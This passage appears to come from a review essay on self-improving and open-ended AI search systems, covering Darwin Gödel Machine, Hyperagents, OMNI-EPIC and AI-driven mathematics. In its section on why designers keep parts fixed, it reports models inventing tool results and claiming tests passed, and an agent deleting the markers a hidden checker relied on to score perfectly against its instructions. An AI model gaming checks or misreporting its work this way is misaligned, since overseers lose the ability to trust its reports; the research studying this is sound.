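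The criticism is sound, although the evidence for the size of the effect comes from widening a single problem. The confinement also seems partly avoidable, because the function with eight terms answers the same mathematical question as the one with four. An evaluator that accepted any number of terms could have let the search find the better form by itself, as long as the evaluator could check long series accurately (Gideoni and colleagues ran into numerical errors beyond eight terms). But whoever writes the evaluator has to foresee which answers might be worth accepting.

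### What changes during a run

We cannot tell from a final score how a search reached it, so Pelleriti and colleagues collected complete records of 121 runs in a dataset called EvoTrace. The runs cover four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve), five language models and 16 tasks, six of them mathematical problems and ten from programming contests. A companion tool, EvoReplay, can restart a search from any recorded point with one thing changed.

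In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. They usually returned only about five iterations after being deleted. The share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Some of this may be useful, since undoing a bad edit also brings back deleted lines. But the frameworks show the model only a few earlier programs at a time, which may often leave out what it has already tried.

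Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model sort every edit into nine types. The most common type changed numerical constants, such as a step size or a number of repetitions. Structural changes to the program were rarer but more often useful. The odds of a better score were 1.55 times as high for edits that changed the program's architecture, 1.61 times as high for those that made it more efficient, and 3.58 times as high for those that added an external software library. The last figure is the least certain because it is based on only 104 edits and the model's labels for this type agreed poorly with a human's.

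Since so many edits only adjust constants, an ordinary optimisation method might do the same job more cheaply. To test this, Pelleriti and colleagues write a program as $p = s(\theta)$, where $s$ is its structure and $\theta$ the list of its constants. They took a program $s_0$ from the middle of a run, kept its structure and looked for the best constants:

$$f^{*}_{\mathrm{BO}}(s_0) = \max_{\theta} f(s_0(\theta)),$$

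where $f$ is the score. The search for $\theta$ used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier results to choose which values to try next, and it had only 24 evaluations. (In practice it therefore finds a good value of $\theta$, not necessarily the best.)

The tuned program matched or beat the best program from the entire run in 13 of 15 cases. In the most extreme case, a run on the Heilbronn problem had ended at 0.521, and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886. On these mathematical problems, a search could often stop earlier and leave the rest to an optimiser that uses little compute. The language model still had to supply the structure, because tuning constants cannot turn a program that places circles in a fixed ring into one that optimises the whole layout.

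All the runs lasted only 100 iterations. AlphaEvolve's runs typically involve thousands of samples, which would give a rare change in structure a much better chance of appearing. But repetition increased over time, so longer runs with the same frameworks might waste more of their iterations.

EvoReplay can also show whether a breakthrough was luck. For 36 programs that had set a new best score in their run, Pelleriti and colleagues sent the original prompt to a model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, were almost never identical to the original, and typically reached 76% of its score. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible, which seems too generous because a program with 76% of the record score may well be worse than the parent it was meant to improve. A search that keeps its best attempt can benefit from a lucky result even if the same prompt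 would seldom produce it again.

On the programming contests, the search uses results from public tests while the contest uses private ones, so a better public score did not always mean a better program. On one problem, OpenEvolve's best program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's best program lost 1,610, although its public score had improved. Two of the four frameworks overfitted in this way on at least 30% of the problems.

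### An agent that plans its own search

In all four of those frameworks, the outer loop controls what the model sees. AgentDiscover, the system by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, gives this control to a coding agent. The agent works in its own folder, where it can write tools and run experiments before it submits a program for scoring. A separate database records every idea, every submitted program with its parents and score, and lessons from earlier sessions. The agent chooses how to search this database.

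When the agent gets stuck or its context becomes too expensive to reread, it writes down what it has learned and stops. A new agent with an empty context then continues from the same database. After more than five programs without progress, a fresh start made an improvement more likely.

The agents wrote more than 2,500 database queries, and some of these directly address the weaknesses of fixed loops. On a task about moving data between cloud providers, nearly all the best programs used the same family of methods. One agent asked for the best program outside that family, to decide whether another approach was worth trying. Another agent searched the lessons for algorithms that earlier sessions had recommended but nobody had tried. Agents also submitted programs they expected to score badly, to test a hypothesis. A fixed rule that rewards only high scores would treat these as failures. Farahbakhsh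 and colleagues did not measure how often the agents repeated deleted code, so we don't know whether access to the full history reduces the repetition found in EvoTrace.

One of AgentDiscover's tasks was to make a small program run in as few cycles as possible on a simulated processor. After spending $25, it had a program that took 1,016 cycles, while the best of four other systems still needed 1,098 after spending $118. AgentDiscover's final program took 960. The gap was similar in a second run, at 1,010 cycles against 1,139. On nine tasks with repeated runs, AgentDiscover had the better average every time. Its programs would also have won seven past programming contests against the human competitors.

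AgentDiscover was compared with other complete systems, so it is not clear how far it would beat Hill Sampling or independent sampling at the same cost. Some of its leads are also tiny. On one inequality where lower is better, it reached 1.50274, against 1.50282 for CORAL, another system in which agents run the search. Its advantage seems largest where a program has many parts to improve and the agent can learn from its own experiments.

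AgentDiscover lets its agents choose the parents, the method and the order of work, which removes one of the restrictions that people place on a search. The task and the evaluator stay the same throughout a run. *AlgoEvo* (2026), another agent-run system, also fixes the starting code, the parts that the agent may edit, the evaluator and the number of evaluations in advance. Such an agent could notice that a starting program tries only small integers and write a different one, if the rules let it edit that part, but it could not submit eight terms to an evaluator that accepts three numbers.

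Designers have good reason not to let the agent change the evaluator. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier research gave high scores to programs that did not solve the task. With one of these evaluators, for a signal-processing problem, AgentDiscover scored 0.926, the highest of the five systems, but only 0.795 after the researchers closed the loophole.

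## Agents that rewrite their own code

The agents in AgentDiscover plan their own search, but what they find does not change the agents. Other systems include the search program itself in the search space. These systems come closest to the ideal behind the Turing-completeness argument, because a space that contains every program also contains better programs for searching it.

An agent of this kind solves tasks, such as repairing software, and also writes the next version of itself. The part that writes new versions, called the *improver* here, consists of ordinary code and prompts wrapped around a language model.

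### Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues built Meta Agent Search in 2024 to demonstrate the search in code that they had argued for. Its improver, the meta agent, never changes. One round goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes an idea for a new agent and writes the code.
2. GPT-4 reviews its draft twice to make sure that the design is new.
3. The outer loop tests the agent on a set of questions. If the code crashes, GPT-4 gets up to five attempts to repair it.
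4. The agent enters the archive with its score.

The archive starts with well-known hand-designed agents, such as one that samples several answers and takes a vote. The improver may write any code in the function that defines an agent, but its own instructions, the language models, the questions and the scoring stay fixed.

In one experiment, Hu and colleagues ran the search for 25 rounds on ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They used only grids of up to five by five cells, with 20 puzzles for the search and 60 for the final test. To save money, they ran the new agents on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the one that designed them. The best new agent solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, against 8.0% for the best hand-designed agent. This small lead is slightly inflated because they picked the top agents by their test scores.

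These scores are now only of historical interest, but the run shows how an archive can help. In round 3, GPT-4 wrote an agent that generates several answers, refines them and combines the best, and many later agents reused this pattern. The best agent also had an elaborate feedback mechanism that combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, though none of those ideas had immediately led to a high score.

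Changing the language model made a much larger difference than the search did. Self-Refine, a hand-designed agent that criticises and corrects its own answers, solved 6.7% of the puzzles with GPT-3.5 and 39.3% with Claude Sonnet. The discovered agents were still useful with Claude Sonnet, where one of them reached 48.3%. Meta Agent Search could not have switched models itself. It also could not improve the part of itself that designs new agents, which Hu and colleagues left for future work.

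### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) uses a single coding agent both to repair software and to modify the agent's own code, which makes the improver editable. Editing an agent's code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at repairing other people's software should also get better at modifying its own. The system tests each new version on a benchmark, whereas the original Gödel machine needed a proof before each rewrite.

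The starting agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each round:

1. The outer loop picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement, worded like a request to a software developer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code.
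4. The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the strongest agents get a longer test.
5. Any agent that still works enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The outer loop favours parents that score well and have few children. If an agent solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

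$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

For three imaginary agents, this gives:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.10 |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 |

The loop is nearly three times as likely to pick B as A, although A is the better agent. It even picks C half as often as A. Picking weaker agents can help. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents.

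Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python software projects. The share of problems it solved rose from 20% to 50%. The agent's changes to its own code were sensible engineering. For example, it added a tool that replaces a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file, and it started making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

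A second experiment used Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so nearly a third of the apparent gain did not carry over to the full benchmark.

The remaining gains seem to be real improvements in the agent. In the SWE-bench run, o1 had access to the benchmark's private tests for the failed task and might have passed on the answers, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs or the edits. The agent from that run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot without further search, almost as much as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot.

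Changing the model gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of problems, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But the Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the starting agent by only slightly more than one percentage point with each of two Claude models.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues compared it with three simpler versions:

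| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full system did best on both benchmarks, but a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run with a fixed improver or without the archive. The gap might be smaller if all three versions had the same budget.

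The design relies on agents getting better at editing their own code as they get better at the benchmark tasks. If the benchmark tested poetry, writing better poems would not make an agent better at this. The step in which o1 proposes an improvement is also hand-written for coding, and no agent can change it.

### Hyperagents

In Zhang and colleagues' *Hyperagents*, a hyperagent is a program with two parts, a task agent and an improver that can edit both parts. The improver can read the code and results of all earlier hyperagents, and it chooses what to change without a separate model proposing improvements. The hyperagent's task does not need to resemble programming.

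The starting program is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the answer. Its improver can run commands and edit files, and is instructed to modify any part of the code. The outer loop picks parents, tests their offspring and keeps an archive, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. In the first, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the second, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores the behaviour of a simulated four-legged robot while the robot learns by trial and error. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new reward function to get the robot's body as high off the ground as possible, which jumping does better than standing tall.

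They also ran versions of the system with one part removed. Let $a$ be the parent, $a_0$ the starting hyperagent and $\mathcal{A}$ the archive. In the full system, the parent's own improver writes the new hyperagent:

$$a' = a.\text{modify}(a, \mathcal{A}).$$

With a fixed improver, the starting hyperagent makes every edit:

$$a' = a_0.\text{modify}(a, \mathcal{A}).$$

A version without the archive keeps the self-editing improver, but each new hyperagent replaces the last one. Each method had five runs. The medians on the final test, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

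| Method | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.71 (0.59–0.75) | 0.37 (0.36–0.44) |
| Fixed improver | 0.00 (0.00–0.13) | 0.21 (0.18–0.35) |
| No archive | 0.00 (0.00–0.56) | 0.12 (0.00–0.35) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.00 (0.00–0.51) | 0.00 (0.00–0.09) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.59 (0.57–0.65) | 0.35 (0.31–0.39) |

This is close to a controlled test of the Turing-completeness argument. All five methods search Python programs with frozen models, so the others could also express any agent that the full system found. The differences in results must therefore come from how the methods search. On paper review, the search method determines whether a typical run achieves anything.

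The zeros exaggerate the effect, however. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on paper review, but the starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were not in the required format and the evaluator could not read them. Much of the rise to 0.71 therefore came from learning to give readable answers. The scoring also makes this first step hard to find. An almost readable answer gets no more credit than a hopeless one, and an agent that gets none of its first ten papers right skips the full evaluation on both tasks.

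The simpler versions are also rather weak baselines. The fixed improver is the crude one from the start of the run, and a carefully written one might do much better. The version without an archive has to continue from its latest edit even if that edit made things worse. A version that kept the best hyperagent so far, as Hill Sampling does with programs, would be a fairer test of whether a varied archive is necessary. The wide interval for the version without an archive suggests that it learned to answer in the right format in at least one of its five runs.

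The comparison with the customised Darwin Gödel Machine is more demanding, because the researchers rewrote that system's step for proposing improvements to suit tasks other than coding. The full hyperagent system had the higher median on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. With five runs, the test they used can detect only very consistent differences. If each run counts as one observation, even a method that wins all five comparisons gets a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03. The results support the claim that an editable improver can replace some hand-tuning, but not that it does better than hand-tuning.

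Hyperagents showed no clear advantage on coding itself. With the same models and number of rounds, they improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, while the Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Without being asked, the improvers added code to record scores across generations and a memory for notes about what had worked. Both are standard tools in software projects, so a language model trained on such projects would be quite likely to propose them. In one run, the notes showed that an edit had made the reviewer so lenient that it accepted 94% of papers, and the next edit introduced explicit grounds for rejection. The improver also found that telling the reviewer to be "rigorous and critical" was unreliable, and replaced this with a checklist and decision rules.

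### A transferred improver

A better score on paper review could come from a better task agent, a better improver or both. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the finished runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The grader has to give each solution one of four grades, matching human experts.

The experiment used the hyperagent from each of the five runs whose descendants had improved on it most, with quick improvements given more weight. Each hyperagent's improver was then frozen and used to write new task agents for 50 rounds. The gain is the best new agent's test score minus the starting agent's, with the best agent chosen on separate questions.

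| Carried over from the earlier runs | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the improver. This is the best evidence in *Hyperagents* that the system had become better at improving agents, not just at reviewing papers or writing reward functions. When the researchers transferred agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine in the same way, the median gain was zero.

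Some of the benefit may again come from fixing the answer format. The starting grader also scored 0.0 because the evaluator could not read its output, and the transferred improvers came from runs that had already solved the same problem in paper review. But random guessing among the four grades would score only 0.25, so a gain of 0.62 also requires some skill at grading.

A longer experiment suggests that the transferred improvers provide a head start more than a higher limit. After 200 rounds with self-editing on, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median score of 0.64, while runs that began with the crude starting hyperagent reached 0.61. The difference was not significant. If each improvement made later ones much easier, the head start would probably have grown into a larger lead, though scores this high may be harder to raise.

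The system can also improve a good hand-designed agent. Zhang and colleagues combined a transferred improver with ProofAutoGrader, an existing grader for the same benchmark. On the full benchmark, the share of correct grades rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new grader recognised more of the partly or almost correct solutions but slightly fewer of the fully correct ones.

### What the agents can and cannot edit

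Each of the three systems lets the search change more of the agent than its predecessor did:

| Component | Meta Agent Search | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that solves the task | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Code that writes new versions | Fixed | Editable | Editable |
| Step that decides what to improve | Fixed | Fixed | Editable |
| Rules for using the archive | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
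| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Weights of the language model | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

The lower half of the table hardly changes, although the scoring code and the rules for using an archive can also be written in Python. A hyperagent could write a different scoring program in its own folder, but the outer loop would never use it.

Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds and suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible. One possible remedy is to let the tasks change along with the agents. The experiments do not test these explanations separately, and the frozen model could matter just as much.

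They did try making parent selection editable. The outer loop began by picking parents at random, and at each round the newest hyperagent's code chose the next parents. Averaged over paper review and robot rewards, the median test scores were:

| Parent selection | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.43 (0.41–0.43) |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.49 (0.39–0.51) |
| Hand-written rule | 0.53 (0.38–0.59) |

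None of the differences was significant, so this is weak evidence for any ranking. The edits themselves are more informative. All five runs soon produced versions of the upper confidence bound, a textbook method for dividing effort between options that look good and options that one has hardly tried. It adds a bonus to each agent's score, in this case proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n+1}},$$

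where $n$ is the number of children the agent already has and $N$ the total number of children. An agent with few children gets a large bonus. Later edits added rewards for variety and recency, and some increased exploration when progress slowed.

Zhang and colleagues think the resulting rules were too complicated and too sensitive to their settings. Another possible weakness is that the newest hyperagent always controls the selection, even if its last edit was poor. All five runs also turned to the same well-known method. Making the selection rule editable allows the search to invent a new one, but the language model still tends to propose existing rules.

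In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) changed the outer loop by hand. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits itself learns only from its own history. In their system, two parents share their past edits, failed attempts and test results, and each uses the combined record to produce a child. Their system solved 71.0% of SWE-bench problems, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with about the same number of agents. Both systems switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the agents, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the better model accounts for part of their system's rise from 20% to 71% over the whole run.

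Their rule for picking parents is also less generous. It ranks agents by

$$\alpha\sqrt{\text{novelty}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the agent's score and novelty measures how much the tasks it solves differ from those solved by the most similar agents. Only the top two become parents. Weng and colleagues thus gave up the Darwin Gödel Machine's guarantee that any agent in the archive may be picked, and still did better. The two systems differ in other ways, so this does not show that the guarantee is useless, but sharing what the agents had learned apparently mattered more.

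### Why designers leave some parts fixed

An agent that could edit its own scoring program could replace it with one that gives every agent full marks. All later agents would then get the same score, so the scores would no longer distinguish progress from damage in the outer loop. A stable search therefore needs some standard that the agents cannot rewrite at will.

One Darwin Gödel Machine experiment showed that keeping the scoring code out of an agent's reach is not always enough. Instead of using a tool, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote the command and an invented result as ordinary text, including reports that all tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to evolve an agent that would stop doing this. The agent's code recorded each real tool use with special markers, and a hidden checker looked for imitations by searching the model's own text for the same markers.

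The checker for invented results was fixed and hidden from the agents, but it relied on markers that they could remove. One agent reached a perfect score after only two edits by deleting the code that wrote these markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues add that such cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the checking code. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 honestly, for instance by removing invented tool calls from the text.

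The researchers who built hyperagents kept the scoring, task data, language model and number of rounds outside the editable code. Their stated reasons were safety, preventing agents from gaming the evaluation, and keeping runs comparable. If one hyperagent could give itself easier tasks or more rounds, a higher score would be weak evidence that it was better than another. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers fixed the outer loop for a different reason, which was that evolving it as well might have needed vastly more computing.

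Other precautions limit what a bad edit can do. Hyperagents run in isolated containers with time and memory limits and no general access to the internet. The system also logs every edit for later inspection. The agents can't see the final test questions, so they can't copy the answers, but they can still exploit weaknesses in the scoring they see during the search.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* argues more generally that open-ended systems are hard to keep predictable, aligned with human aims and under control because they continually produce new behaviour. A safety test can cover only behaviour that its designers thought of, and a system that keeps changing may soon do something else. In a self-editing agent, an unwanted change to the improver can also affect every later version. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar worry about the Darwin Gödel Machine: after many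 rounds, the code might become too complicated for people to understand. They mention, as one option, including a part of the system that the agents can never modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

These are good reasons for fixed components, but they make the search less open-ended. A fixed set of tasks can measure only a limited amount of improvement. The researchers could loosen some restrictions at little risk, for example by letting agents in a sealed container choose parents, but letting agents rewrite the standard by which people judge them would be much riskier.

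### Frozen models and models that improve

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent as a language model with weights $\theta$ inside a scaffold $\Sigma$, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An agent can improve through either:

$$\theta_t \to \theta_{t+1} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Sigma_t \to \Sigma_{t+1}.$$

Changing the scaffold is usually faster and easier to undo than changing the weights, but gains from changing the weights can last longer and carry over to many tasks. Meta Agent Search, the Darwin Gödel Machine, hyperagents and group-evolving agents all change only the scaffold. A better scaffold can make fuller use of the model's existing abilities, for example by checking its answers, but the same frozen model still writes every edit.

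AI companies, by contrast, regularly train new models, and AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. If AI can help produce a better model, and that model can help produce the next one, the proposer improves too, which would avoid one of the main limits on hyperagents.

A newer model may find programs that its predecessor would almost never write. But faster progress in the models would not by itself show how much AI had contributed, because larger training runs, better data and new ideas from human researchers also improve them. A controlled test, similar to the one for hyperagents, would have two teams with the same staff, data and computing budget try to train a better model, with only one team using AI assistance.

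## Where new problems and judgements of interest come from

Every self-editing agent in the previous section worked on tasks that people had chosen. An open-ended search needs new problems and a way to tell which are worth attempting, because pointless variety is easy to produce. For example, a program could keep generating tasks in which a robot must kick a ball at a spot one millimetre further to the left than the last.

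### How OMNI-EPIC invents tasks

OMNI-EPIC, the 2024 system by Faldor and colleagues, gives both jobs to language models. It trains a simulated robot, and its archive starts with three task descriptions, one of which is to cross a bridge with gaps. A round goes like this:

1. The outer loop picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including ones the robot failed to learn.
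2. A language model reads these and describes a new task, which should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
3. A model translates the description into Python functions that set up the world, advance it step by step, calculate the reward and end the attempt. If the code doesn't compile, the model gets up to five tries to repair it.
4. A model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly new.
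5. The robot practises the task by reinforcement learning, starting from what it learned on the most similar task it has solved.
6. A further piece of generated code checks whether the robot succeeded. If it did, the task enters the archive. If it did not, the model can make the task easier, and after a limited number of attempts the task enters the archive as a failure.

In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The model then proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned that too. After the robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the boxes.

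The experiments covered only a small part of what Faldor and colleagues consider possible in principle:

| | In principle | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| World | Anything computable | Whatever the model could build in PyBullet, a physics simulator |
| Agent | Any robot | One wheeled robot with six actions, such as turning and jumping |
| Long run | Endless | 200 rounds without any training, on the assumption that the robot could learn every task |
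| Runs with training | Endless | Five short ones, with 23 tasks in the one shown in detail |

The researchers acknowledge that the system is not yet Darwin Complete (able to create any possible learning environment) and attribute this mainly to the simulator. They propose letting the model write any code, including new simulators. This would enlarge the search space, but the simulator did not end the long run. The team stopped it after more than 200 tasks because of the computing cost, according to Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*

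After 200 rounds, the tasks were quite different from the three starting ones. The starting tasks had no moving objects, while later ones had buttons, levers and moving obstacles. Clune's favourite was clearing dishes from the tables of a crowded restaurant. But the robot never tried these tasks, so nobody knows how many it could have learned.

### Language models as judges of interest

Faldor and colleagues use a language model as the judge because earlier formulas for interest failed when a system optimised them. For example, a rule that rewards any task the robot can learn from will accept an endless series of slightly different kicks. A model trained on human writing has presumably learned something about which differences people care about. Interest depends on the observer, so imitating people is reasonable if people will use the results.

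One experiment removed both the judge and the prompt's request for interesting tasks. The tasks became less varied, as measured by how many boxes they filled on a map of their descriptions and code. The system also produced fewer tasks that were learnable, solved and interesting. Removing the archive had similar effects.

However, the evidence for the judge is weaker than it looks. The test of variety used three runs per method. If each run counts as one observation, the exact version of the statistical test cannot give a p-value below 0.05, even if all three runs beat all three controls. The other measure used a language model to score which tasks were interesting. Human judges would have made this a better test, because scoring with a model favours a system that also uses a model to generate interesting tasks.

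Fifty human judges agreed with the success check in 72.7% of cases, so the archive probably contains some tasks that the robot never actually learned.

Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at Oxford, told Science News that such systems are not truly open-ended, because their language models learned from human data and no longer change. Clune hopes that as a system's library of stepping stones grows, the system will eventually move away from its human origins. A run of 200 tasks is too short to show whether this would happen.

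### Picbreeder without people

Picbreeder was a website, launched in 2008, where visitors bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by turning the coordinates of every point into a colour. Visitors looked at random variations of a picture, picked the ones they liked as parents of the next generation, and eventually published a result for others to continue. Nobody set them a goal, yet they produced recognisable pictures of faces, insects and cars.

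*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the site and replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In each session, a model sees 100 pictures from the shared archive and either continues one of them or starts from random networks. It then chooses parents from 15 pictures in each of 20 generations and publishes one picture with a title. Fresh copies of the model rate the archive, and the ratings affect which pictures later sessions see. At first, the models could decide when to publish, but they published quickly and ended their sessions.

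Most experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, with 2,000 sessions per run and six runs per setting. Earle and colleagues compared the archives on four measures:

- *Recognisable objects* is how closely the best-matching pictures resemble 1,824 named objects, according to a model that compares images with words.
- *Visual range* is how far apart the pictures lie in an embedding. The researchers pick 100 widely spaced pictures and measure how large a sphere around each one must be for the spheres to contain the whole archive.
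- *Range of meaning* is the same calculation for one-sentence captions written by a model.
- *Tree balance* is higher if many pictures have descendants, and lower if most of the archive descends from a few favourites.

| Who chose the pictures | Recognisable objects | Visual range | Range of meaning | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Model, standard setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
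| Model that sees only the current step | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Model, with a quarter of its choices random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

In the standard setting, the model received the current step and the one before. Its pictures were more recognisable than those from random choice but hardly more varied. When it received only the current step, its pictures were less varied than those from random choice. Models with little context often published the same picture, or one almost like it, dozens of times. More context did not reliably prevent this repetition. When given ten earlier steps, the models filled several archives with near-photographic views of soda cans from above.

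The networks and mutations were essentially the same as on the original site, so the set of possible pictures hardly changed. Most of the difference therefore comes from who chose the pictures, though people also had more control over how long a session lasted and which pictures they saw.

The family trees suggest what the people did differently. In one human line of descent, a face led to an eye, then a frog, then a car. A model reached a similar car by way of an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. This is only one pair of examples, but it fits an older finding that Earle and colleagues cite. When researchers evolved networks to match pictures that people had bred, the search failed, presumably because the early ancestors of a car look nothing like a car, whereas someone who simply liked the frog would have kept it.

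Giving the model 1,000 different personalities, each a short text in the prompt, brought the archive close to the human one on most measures and slightly above it in range of meaning. But 10 to 20% of these pictures were dense patterns that meant nothing to the researchers. The captioning model apparently gave them many different descriptions, which inflated the score. On the other hand, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because thousands of people probably used Picbreeder, while each run relied on a single model. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro and had a stronger tendency to keep refining the same forms.

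### What accumulated in TerraLingua

The agents in *TerraLingua* have even less direction than Picbreeder's users, who at least knew that they were there to make pictures. The agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, need food to survive, and die after at most 100 steps. They can move, talk, share or steal energy, have offspring and write *artifacts*, short texts that stay in the world after their creator dies. Other agents can read, edit, move or destroy these texts. Each run starts with 20 agents, all driven by an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and lasts up to 3,000 steps.

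A Claude model that plays no part in the world reads the records afterwards and scores each artifact's novelty from 0 to 5 against everything written before it in that run. Another Claude model works out which earlier artifacts influenced each one.

The agents built on each other's texts. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for collaboration, then to rules for sharing energy, and then to a master plan that drew on other agents' food maps. In the main setting, the longest chain of descent averaged 175 artifacts, far more than any agent could have written alone. When agents could write artifacts but not read them, the chains stayed short and the agents divided less work among themselves.

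Novelty accumulated much more slowly. Most artifacts scored zero, and in the main setting only 0.4% scored above 3. With plentiful food and a longer memory for the agents, the share rose to about 1.6%, but the chains of descent were shorter (102 on average). Those runs also ended sooner, after 419 steps instead of 1,671, so each artifact had fewer predecessors to differ from. Asking the agents to be creative did not raise the share of novel artifacts. Agents given that instruction wrote nearly twice as many artifacts each, neglected to find food, and died out after 108 steps on average.

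The novelty scores should be read with some caution. The first artifact in one run, "Hello, I'm alive!", scored 5 because there was nothing to compare it with. The judge also gave a 4 to the description of an "Energy Sharing Hub" that would transfer 10 energy when activated. The hub could not transfer anything, because artifacts are only text and the world has no action that activates them.

This may be a more basic limit than the choice of model. An agent in TerraLingua can invent a new rule or institution if other agents accept it, but it cannot invent a tool that does something new by itself. If the artifacts were programs that the world executed, a good one could change what later agents can do.

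### The proofs of 2026

Picbreeder and TerraLingua suggest that models without a set goal tend to repeat themselves. Some models given a goal have made new discoveries, and the best evidence for this comes from mathematics.

Suppose we place $n$ points on a plane and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Four points can form two equilateral triangles with a shared side, giving five such pairs. A large square grid gives about $2n$. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* identifies as class field theory, part of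 number theory. Within days, mathematicians had used related techniques to solve other important problems.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 372 more results, from about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed.

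djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. One might suspect that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, since a computer can try a great many candidates. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

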